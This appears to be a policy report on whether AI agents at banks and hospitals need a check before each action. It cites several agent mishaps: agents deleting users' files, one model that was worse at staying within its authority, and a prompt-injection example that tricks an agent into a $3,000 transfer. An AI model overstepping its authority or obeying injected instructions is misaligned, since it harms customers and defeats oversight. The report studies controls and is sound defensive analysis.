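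### The Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. By then brokers were sending most orders by computer, so a single fault could produce thousands of bad orders before anyone noticed. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to limit this risk. Its main demands carry over easily to the bank's refund agent:

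| What the broker's controls must do | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Reject orders above set limits on price or size | Refuse a refund of more than $100 |
| Reject orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a credit or capital limit | Refuse a refund that would exceed the day's total for the customer or the bank |
| Reject orders that look like duplicates | Refuse a second refund of the same fee |
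| Block trades in securities that the customer or firm may not trade | Refuse an email to anyone but the customer |
| Let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems | Accept calls only from the approved agent |
| Report trades to surveillance staff immediately | Report each refund to staff as soon as it is paid |

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker can use another company's software, but has to examine it and can't rely only on the vendor's claims. Only the broker may adjust the limits during the day. The one exception lets a broker hand some of the regulatory checks to another broker that knows the end customer better, but the first broker remains responsible for them.

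The rule applies to every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. The checks must be automated if any electronic system is involved in executing the trade. They can be manual if the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person.

These staff answers are not binding, and they describe computers that follow "a pre-programmed set of instructions", which describes a language model poorly. But the rule applies to an order regardless of what produced it, so if a broker's AI agent sent orders to an exchange, the broker would almost certainly need the same automated checks.

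Each broker chooses its own limits, but SEC staff expect it to be able to show why it chose them, how they meaningfully limit its exposure, and how it keeps them up to date. Nobody has to certify that a trade is a good idea, so a foolish order within the limits goes through, much like a refund based on a misread record.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market.

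1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
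4. On 1 August, orders with the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

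Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and this made those servers run Power Peg too.

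Knight did have controls, and the SEC's order explains why each one failed:

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault was inside the router, after these checks |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It allowed orders near the market price, and did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
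| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | It was not connected to anything that could block an order |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they happened, sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The positions came to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit. Senior staff saw them building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account held positions from several sources.

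The SEC concluded that Knight needed a control immediately before orders went to the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A bank would have a similar gap if it screened customers' messages before they reached the model but did not check the refunds the model requested. The case helps show where a check has to be, but not how often an AI agent would go wrong, because Knight's router was a conventional program.

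### A defective certificate

Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and decided that the controls complied. According to the SEC, the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar ones elsewhere.

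In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found that this did not certify that the controls complied. The chief executive had not noticed the wording and believed the controls did comply, so a correctly worded certificate would have been valid in form but false.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was 38 times as large as the penalty, and fear of another such loss is probably a stronger reason than the fine for a broker to have good controls.

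### Model-risk guidance that leaves agents out

US banks have no equivalent rule for agents. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The new guidance is called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covers how banks should develop, test and monitor models, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

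The guidance also excludes rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A permission check that compares a refund with $100 fits that description. The guidance would therefore cover the bank's credit-scoring model, but not its agent or the check that limits the agent.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, accepts that the old guidance was a bad fit for language models but objects that the regulators removed it without putting anything in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they monitor and test their agents. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

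The guidance leaves out agents, but the bank must still follow the law whichever software it uses. That includes the standards on clear lines of authority and the privacy rule that the email to the landlord might break.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went further on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence*. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. The Trump administration adopted the term in an executive order.

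The framework has sixteen components under six headings, and the first heading is purpose. It concerns the actions that an agent "is permitted to execute", which is close to what this report calls authority. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may write down before it deploys an agent and after any material change. For the refund agent, the document might look like this:

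| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What it is designed to do | Resolve complaints about fees |
| What it is not designed to do | Give investment advice or handle suspected fraud |
| Who may start it | A customer who has logged in |
| Data and systems it may use | That customer's record, the payments system and email |
| Actions it may take | Refund up to $100 and write to the customer |
| When a person reviews or suspends it | A refund above $100 is due, or a message reaches anyone else |

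These entries contain most of what someone would need to write the policy for a permission check. But a bank could complete the document and still put the limits only in the model's instructions. The framework has a separate heading for controls that may prevent unauthorised actions, but it does not require any particular control.

The framework's main principle is that the strength of a bank's controls "could increase" with the harm that an agent's failure or misuse might cause. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the possible consequences, how much power to act it has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster's summary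 adds factors such as whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data is, and how broad the agent's permissions are.

This is a sensible way to rank agents, but the refund agent could fit two tiers. Its $100 refunds would put it in a low tier, while its ability to email account details could put it in a higher one. A bank might do better to rank each of the agent's tools separately.

The framework does not set expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no enforceable standards and that examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. OCC regulations bar examiners from formally criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they can cite guidance as an example of sound practice. A bank therefore can't violate the framework, but it may have to explain to an examiner why it did something else.

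Examiners were asking about AI well before November. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise it in every routine examination. They ask:

- what technical limits a bank has placed on a model's behaviour;
- how people review its work;
- whether the bank can shut it down in an emergency, and which staff may do so;
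- whether there is a documented backup plan;
- whether outside suppliers meet comparable standards;
- whether AI tools use data they have no permission to use.

The Reuters report relied on three unnamed people, who described the process mainly as fact-finding. The regulators had not required specific practices. Banks still have a reason to prepare good answers to the regulators' questions, and "the agent has been instructed not to" would be a weak answer to the first.

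### What JPMorganChase told the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted in 2026 on good practice for AI. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, dated 22 July, is one of the clearest official statements in favour of checking actions before they run. It describes the controls the bank is building for more advanced agents.

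JPMorganChase argues that a bank has to establish who may access a system and also "what action is permitted, under what circumstances, under whose authority". For agents that have more autonomy or pose more risk, it warns that controls applied before deployment may not be enough, and recommends that firms consider authorising and constraining actions "in-flight, before they take effect".

The bank would also set boundaries at which an agent has to stop. Some actions would be forbidden, while others would need approval from one or two people or extra controls. The bank regards human approval as an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions, but says human review has practical limits, as firms also told the Bank of England. It recommends looking at patterns in how staff approve and override actions to catch people who approve everything.

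However, JPMorganChase does not want regulators to require any of this from every firm. It asks for illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements, and for controls in proportion to each agent's risk. It also points out that some controls depend on information that outside suppliers hold and a bank may not have.

A large bank has an interest in flexible rules, so its case against uniform requirements is unsurprising. Its support for checks before execution is more informative, because they cost money and slow deployment. But the submission describes a plan and contains no results. According to Tolomia, JPMorganChase intended to deploy agents later in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention, which makes it hard to rely on a person approving each step.

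### Singapore

Singapore addresses agents more directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial firms, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that cover AI agents as well as older kinds of model. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the testing, human oversight and monitoring should be.

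MAS guidelines are not law, and a firm that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. But MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk, which gives the guidelines more force than the OCC's framework. The guidelines let the firm decide whether a given agent needs a check before each action.

A second Singaporean document, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, is more specific. The Infocomm Media Development Authority released it in January 2026, and it is voluntary and applies to any industry. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also warns that approvers may trust an agent too readily.

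At the bank, this advice would support a hard limit on the agent's refunds and a supervisor's approval for anything above it. It would not require the bank to send every refund to a person.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" uses. In finance, these include assessing a person's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Refunding fees is not listed as high-risk, so a bank that uses an agent for this would mainly have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

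Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

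None of this requires a person or a program to approve each action. A bank could comply with a human on the loop, provided that person really could step in. The Act's drafters did demand more for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

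The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore won't apply to a European bank that uses an agent to decide on loans until December 2027, although banking and data-protection law already apply.

Payment law regulates individual actions more strictly than the AI Act does, because its dynamic linking rule already ties a customer's approval to one amount and one payee.

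### Access to hospital records

A US rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to limit access to their electronic record systems to people and software with access rights. The rule is binding and predates AI agents by many years. It also requires every user to have a unique identifier, so a hospital should be able to tell an agent's activity from a nurse's.

The rule requires a check before access, but this check can be much coarser than a permission check on each action. Suppose a hospital lets an agent use its records system to answer patients' questions about appointments. The access control can confirm that the agent is allowed to use the system without establishing that it needed to open a particular patient's psychiatric notes. A separate privacy rule limits many uses of health information to the minimum necessary, but treatment by a doctor is largely exempt, and deciding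 what is necessary usually takes judgement.

The hospital's activity records, which it must review regularly, could reveal that the agent had opened the notes, but only afterwards.

The rule requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. A permission check that denies access when it can't run protects privacy, but it could also keep a doctor from seeing a patient's allergies when they are needed at once. The hospital needs another way for staff to reach the record during an outage, but it should not automatically give the agent the same emergency access.

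### Who pays when a customer's agent makes a mistake

A bank can hardly blame the customer if the bank's own agent sends money to the wrong account. It is much less clear who should pay when the agent belongs to the customer, as with the outside agents that some US banks have begun to block.

Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026, May version) treated all transactions by a person acting for a customer as authorised by the customer, "including those you did not want or intend". The customer alone was responsible, unless the law prohibited this. Wells Fargo offered tools that could limit that person to viewing an account or making certain transactions, but the customer was responsible for supervising them whether or not the bank provided such tools.

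The May agreement described these helpers as people. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that on 24 November Wells Fargo added a section on outside AI agents, which makes customers responsible for what their agents do, even when the agents make mistakes. Several other large US banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes the changes as making customers fully liable for an assistant's incorrect transfers.

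Banks can reasonably argue that they took no part when the customer chose the agent, gave it her password and told it what to do. At a payments industry conference in November, speakers discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to software. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

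The customer can answer that she can't inspect the model or predict its mistakes. If the bank accepts only a password that opens the whole account, she also can't give her agent only part of her authority. The bank is better placed than she is to build a limit that the agent can't exceed.

A contract may not settle the matter, because US law limits what a bank can put in one. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, generally caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer that she reports in time, and she can't sign that protection away. But a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave her password to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this is true even if that person does more than she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account.

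This favours the banks if courts treat an agent like a relative with the password. But the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might treat the company that runs the agent as the person. That would be harder to argue if the customer ran the agent on her own computer. The court might then decide that she had made the transfer herself.

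Prompt injection makes the question harder. Suppose a stranger's web page tricks the customer's agent into sending him $3,000. The bank can point out that she gave the agent her password. She can reply that a thief caused the transfer, and the commentary protects customers when a thief obtains their means of access through fraud. But this thief influenced software that had the password, without ever obtaining it himself.

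Lawyers expect these questions to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into the same question.

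Whoever bears the losses from an agent's mistakes has the stronger reason to prevent them. If customers always bear these losses, banks have little incentive to offer them a safer way to give an agent access than sharing a full password. Making banks always bear them would give banks good reason to block every outside agent, including the ones that work well. A bank could instead let a customer register limits for her agent, such as $200 a day to payees she has already used, and enforce them with a permission check. The customer would then bear losses from the agent's mistakes within those limits, and the bank would bear losses from anything it let through beyond them.

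### What each instrument demands

Customers' contracts aside, only the Market Access Rule clearly demands an automated check on each action.

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Check before each action | Written limits | Human oversight | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Yes, for brokers with market access | Yes, on every order | Yes, the broker sets them in advance | Supervisory procedures, but no approval of each order | Immediate trade reports, yearly review and certificate |
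| US model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 | No, and it leaves out agents | No | None for agents | None for agents | None for agents |
| OCC framework | No | Not specifically | A bank may document them | May increase with the consequences | Suggests testing, monitoring and audit |
| MAS proposed guidelines, Singapore | Not law, but can affect MAS's view of a firm | Not specifically | Inventory and risk rating for each system | Yes, in proportion to risk | Yes, monitoring |
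| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No, voluntary | Human approval at important checkpoints | Recommends limits on tools and access | Yes | Recommends monitoring |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | No, except for confirming biometric matches | The provider must state the intended purpose | Yes | Yes, logs and monitoring |
| US health-information rule | Yes | On access to record systems, but not on the reason for each look-up | Yes, access rights | No approval of each access | Yes, activity records and regular review |

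## Whether every action needs a check

Outside stock trading, the law mostly lets an institution choose which of its agent's actions to check. People who recommend permission checks disagree about which actions need one. The strong claim is that software should check every action an agent takes in a regulated institution before it runs. AWS comes close to this by telling developers to authorise every tool call. The weak claim is that only consequential or hard-to-undo actions need a check. JPMorganChase's recommendations are nearer to this, as is *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs.

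### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

A bank can usually take back $80 that its agent refunded by mistake, but if a hospital's agent emails a patient's psychiatric notes to her employer, nobody can undo the disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how easily they can be undone. This report illustrates those classes with its own examples from a bank.

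| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Look up a branch's opening hours |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Edit a draft letter after saving the old version |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Pay a mistaken refund |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or an outside process | Change who can access an account |
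| R4 | Nobody can recall it or make up for it | Email a customer's transactions to a stranger |

They labelled 536 agent tools, of which 203 change something, and put 115 of those in R4. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he moved 67 to a higher class and six to a lower one. This is a problem for the weak claim, because an action wrongly labelled harmless gets no check.

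A call's class can also depend on its arguments. An email from `send_message` might go to the customer or to a stranger, so software has to check the address to determine whether the call is dangerous. In practice, even under the weak claim, most calls have to pass through an enforcement point, though the rule for harmless ones can be very short. The exceptions are tools that can't do harm whatever the model enters, such as one that only returns opening hours.

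Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see how often different rules would have stopped the agent to ask a person.

| The agent must ask before | Stops in 1,209 harmless runs | Attackers' actions stopped, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| The same, plus web requests after it has read data | 1,904 | 29 |

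Asking only about severe actions reduced interruptions by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 attacks. The last 11 attacks involved fetching a web page, which looks like reading but can send data out in the request. These percentages may not apply to other agents, because the recordings come from one fairly old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 29 attacks are those the researchers could tie to a particular action.

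The figures also count against the strong claim if "check" means asking a person. Under the last rule, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished uninterrupted. An automatic check could apply rules to the same calls and let most through.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides better evidence for the weak claim. Canale and Soulis simulated the back office of an online shop and had a second model review each refund, cancellation, email and stock adjustment, as well as the agent's final step, before it ran. The second model could replace one action per run. In runs that were heading for failure, the five reviewing models they tried raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. They interfered needlessly in one to eight of 25 runs that were going well. Reviewing only the hard-to-undo steps therefore prevented many failures, although it still took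 about nine to eleven reviews per run. The failures were unintentional errors, so the test doesn't show how well such reviews would work against an attacker.

### Read-only access

The bank could take away `issue_refund` and `send_message` and let the agent only read records and answer in the chat. This would prevent the agent from making wrong payments or misdirecting emails. It is also simple to verify, since an agent with no payment tool and no stray credential can't pay anyone.

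Read-only access doesn't prevent an agent from disclosing data, and it can't undo a disclosure. If the agent reads the wrong record, it can repeat its contents to the customer in the chat. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes Meta employees who worried that the company's agent, Muse, was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. A read-only agent at a hospital could expose diagnoses in the same way, so it still needs a check on whose record it opens.

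Some people want to go further with agents that belong to customers. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for authentication, says it is right to limit or end these agents' access until they carry verifiable proof of who they are and what they may do. That is reasonable for now, because a bank needs to know the limits of an agent's authority to check its permissions, and a customer's password alone doesn't show those limits.

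### Drafts that staff carry out

Alternatively, the agent can prepare the refund and a clerk can enter it. The agent then needs no payment credential, so it can't bypass the clerk. This prevents the mistakes that the clerk notices.

Medicine provides some evidence of how many that might be. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to spot, according to the review. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

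People also vary in how carefully they review drafts. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 41% of those using ambient AI said they corrected nearly all of its notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

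A refund is simpler than a clinical note, so a clerk should find errors in it more easily, but the clerk's wages might still cost more than the errors.

### Undoing the action afterwards

An institution that can reverse an action may decide not to check it beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: somebody has recorded that state in full, the agent or its principal already has the power to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a stranger fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. A mistaken refund fails it once the customer has spent the money, though the bank can still claim the money back.

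Researchers built several undo systems in 2025 and 2026. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a snapshot of a file or database before each destructive change, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment. Such work is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that they covered rollback less than any other stage of an agent's operation.

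These systems work best on things the institution controls. *Parallax* concedes that snapshots may not reverse sent emails or calls to other companies' services, and recommends that a person approve such irreversible actions. Rewinding an agent can also add to the harm. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that rewinding doesn't reverse a completed payment, and that the agent may then pay again.

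Undoing an agent's change can destroy good work too. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's edits every time. Merging the versions instead kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's change, and otherwise left the file for a person to sort out. An agent can also do damage when it tries to undo an error itself. In August, one wiped a developer's files this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

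Backups are safer when the agent can't reach them. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

Reversal therefore repairs wrong refunds and lost files if somebody notices in time, but it can't undo a disclosure. *Meta Suspends Muse Chats Sharing Feature After It Left Private Details Exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that researchers gained access to 6,800 shared conversations with Meta's agent, some containing internal company documents. Meta could suspend the sharing feature, but people who had already read the documents would still know what was in them.

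### Delay and work on a copy

Delaying an action can prevent a disclosure, but only if a person or program examines the action before it takes effect. Unlike checking each call immediately, a delay lets the check look at several actions together. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes on a copy, holds its outward actions in an outbox, and examines the whole task before releasing any of them. At the bank, this could catch five $100 refunds to one customer before the first one goes out.

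Working on a copy protects the original as long as the two are separate. The developer who lost 48,000 files had told the agent to use a copy, but the copy contained links to the live files. A copy also goes out of date, so a refund that looks correct in a copy of the ledger made in the morning may duplicate one that a clerk has paid since. And the bank can't pay or email a customer from within a copy. The agent eventually has to act outside it, and the bank then has to decide whether to allow the action.

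### Sampling, audit and liability

Banks don't check every action by their human staff in advance. They review a sample afterwards, and the bank could do this with its agent. Sampling works well for frequent mistakes. If the renamed $80 fee leads to a wrong refund in 1% of 20,000 daily conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

If reviewers recognise the mistake, the bank can fix the instructions that evening and recover most of the money. But if the agent emails one customer's records to a stranger, the same sample has only a 1.5% chance of including that conversation, and finding it wouldn't undo the disclosure. Sampling also has less effect on an agent than on a clerk, because a clerk who knows about the audits may take more care, while the agent keeps making the same mistake until someone changes its model, instructions or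 rules.

A model that is good at auditing failed runs isn't necessarily good at preventing failures. In Canale and Soulis' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at repairing a run once it knew the run had failed, raising success by 45 points. When it had to step in during a run, without knowing how the run would end, it raised success by 31 points, the smallest gain of the five models.

Liability and insurance determine who pays for a mistake after it happens. This can fully remedy a wrong refund, because the loss is only money. Compensation may help a patient whose diagnosis has reached her employer, but it doesn't restore her privacy. The prospect of paying gives an institution a reason to prevent harm, but that wasn't enough for Knight Capital, which lacked the control it needed and lost more than $460 million. An insurer might also require permission checks before it offers cover,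 so relying on insurance could still lead to checks.

### When a check is worth its cost

None of these alternatives prevents every serious harm, but that doesn't make a check worthwhile for every action. A simple test is to check an action when

p × L > c + f × d.

Here *p* is the chance that a call is bad in a way the check would catch, and *L* is the loss that remains after any recovery. Running the check once costs *c*. The check refuses a good call with probability *f*, and each such refusal costs everyone it affects a total of *d*.

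The bank will seldom know *p*, but it can calculate how high *p* must be for a check to save more than it costs. Suppose each wrongly refused call costs $10. An automatic check that costs $0.001 to run and wrongly refuses one good call in 10,000 then costs an average of $0.002 a call. A person's approval that takes $1.50 of staff time and wrongly refuses one good call in 20 costs an average of $2. These figures and the losses below are invented, but the order of the losses is realistic.

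| Tool | Unrecoverable loss per bad call | An automatic check pays if more than | A person's approval pays if more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | $200 | 1 call in 100,000 is bad | 1 call in 100 is bad |
| `issue_refund` | $50 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 25 |
| `send_message` | $1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 |

An exact automatic rule is worth having on all three tools, even if the agent is very reliable. This supports something close to the strong claim for this agent. Asking a person to approve every call is worthwhile only if the agent is quite unreliable, so a person should review only unusual cases, such as an email to a merchant.

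Whether a check is worthwhile depends far more on false refusals than on the milliseconds it takes. AEGIS, which searches tool calls for suspicious patterns, wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. If each false refusal costs $10, that adds an average of 12 cents a call, and a check on refunds would save money only if more than about one refund in 400 was bad.

The cost of writing and maintaining the rules can also matter. If it is $50,000 a year, it adds less than a tenth of a cent to each call at 200,000 calls a day, but almost $7 at 20 calls a day. A small firm with so few calls might do better to have staff carry out the actions its agent drafts.

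The comparison has limits. An average loss of $1,000 per email can obscure a very small chance of sending out thousands of customers' records at once. A bank also cannot excuse a breach of privacy law by showing that preventing it would have cost more.

### The case for fewer controls

People who want fewer controls point out that refusing and waiting also do harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine an agent's main benefit, its ability to work on its own. Oversight can hurt customers as well as the firm. Suppose the duplicate $80 fee has left a customer unable to pay her rent. An agent with no check would refund her in seconds. If a check wrongly holds the refund on Friday and nobody looks at it until Monday, she may owe a late fee by then.

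Wrong refusals probably fall more often on customers with unusual names, accounts or problems, because the people who write the rules think of ordinary cases. Refused customers also bear most of the losses from wrong refusals, so a bank tends to see those losses less clearly than the ones its agent causes. That could easily lead it to check too much.

These are strong reasons not to send routine actions to a person, and to measure false refusals as carefully as blocked attacks, but weaker reasons to drop an exact rule that takes milliseconds and is seldom wrong. The bank can also reduce the harm from a held action by suspending only the steps that depend on it, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests. If the bank holds a refund, for example, the agent can still answer the customer's question about her card.

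Sometimes it is better to let the action through, as when a doctor needs a patient's record in an emergency and the patient could die if access is wrongly refused. The hospital can review the access afterwards.

### Whether better models will make checks unnecessary

As models improve, *p* falls, and a check may eventually stop being worthwhile. Canale and Soulis came across this improvement by accident. They needed repeatable failures for their test and tried to collect them from a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash. It completed 92% of the tasks at the first attempt. Only three failures in 210 attempts happened repeatedly, and none proved stable when the researchers replayed them.

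The argument works for expensive checks but not yet for cheap ones. Today's models may already be reliable enough that having a person approve each small refund costs more than it saves, and a bank should be willing to withdraw such approvals as the evidence improves. Cheap checks are still needed because a model that fails 8% of its tasks is far from sending only one bad email in 500,000, and the bank would need an enormous test to establish a rate that low. A new model can also be worse than its predecessor, as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was at staying within its authority. Even with a much better model, an exact rule would remain useful against attackers, who look for the remaining failures.

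### False confidence and wider powers

A check may also encourage the bank to take more risk. Once managers know that software controls the agent, they may raise its limits, add tools or stop reading its conversations. Suppose a check stops 90% of bad refunds, and the bank responds by raising the refund limit from $100 to $2,000. If the average bad refund grows in proportion, the expected loss doubles, because there are a tenth as many bad refunds but each is 20 times as large.

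Anthropic's classifier for coding agents became the default for many users even though it had missed oversteps in tests. It may still have been an improvement on people approving prompts without reading them. But an institution could mistake the existence of a check for evidence that it is safe to give the agent powers the check was never designed to control.

Removing the check wouldn't solve this, because managers under pressure to save money could still widen an agent's powers. A better remedy is to require a new decision for each increase. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for technology auditors, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls whenever it changes an agent's model, tools, prompt or mandate, with more scrutiny for riskier changes.

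*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (impossible to undo), and the agent must stop for a person's authorisation when its total reaches a limit. The bank might score a refund 0.1 and an email to a merchant 1, with a daily limit of 50. If someone then gave the agent a new tool for emailing merchants, it would reach the limit much sooner, and a person would have to decide whether the bank wanted it to have that much power. The budget works only if the managers who want the new tool can't also raise the limit.
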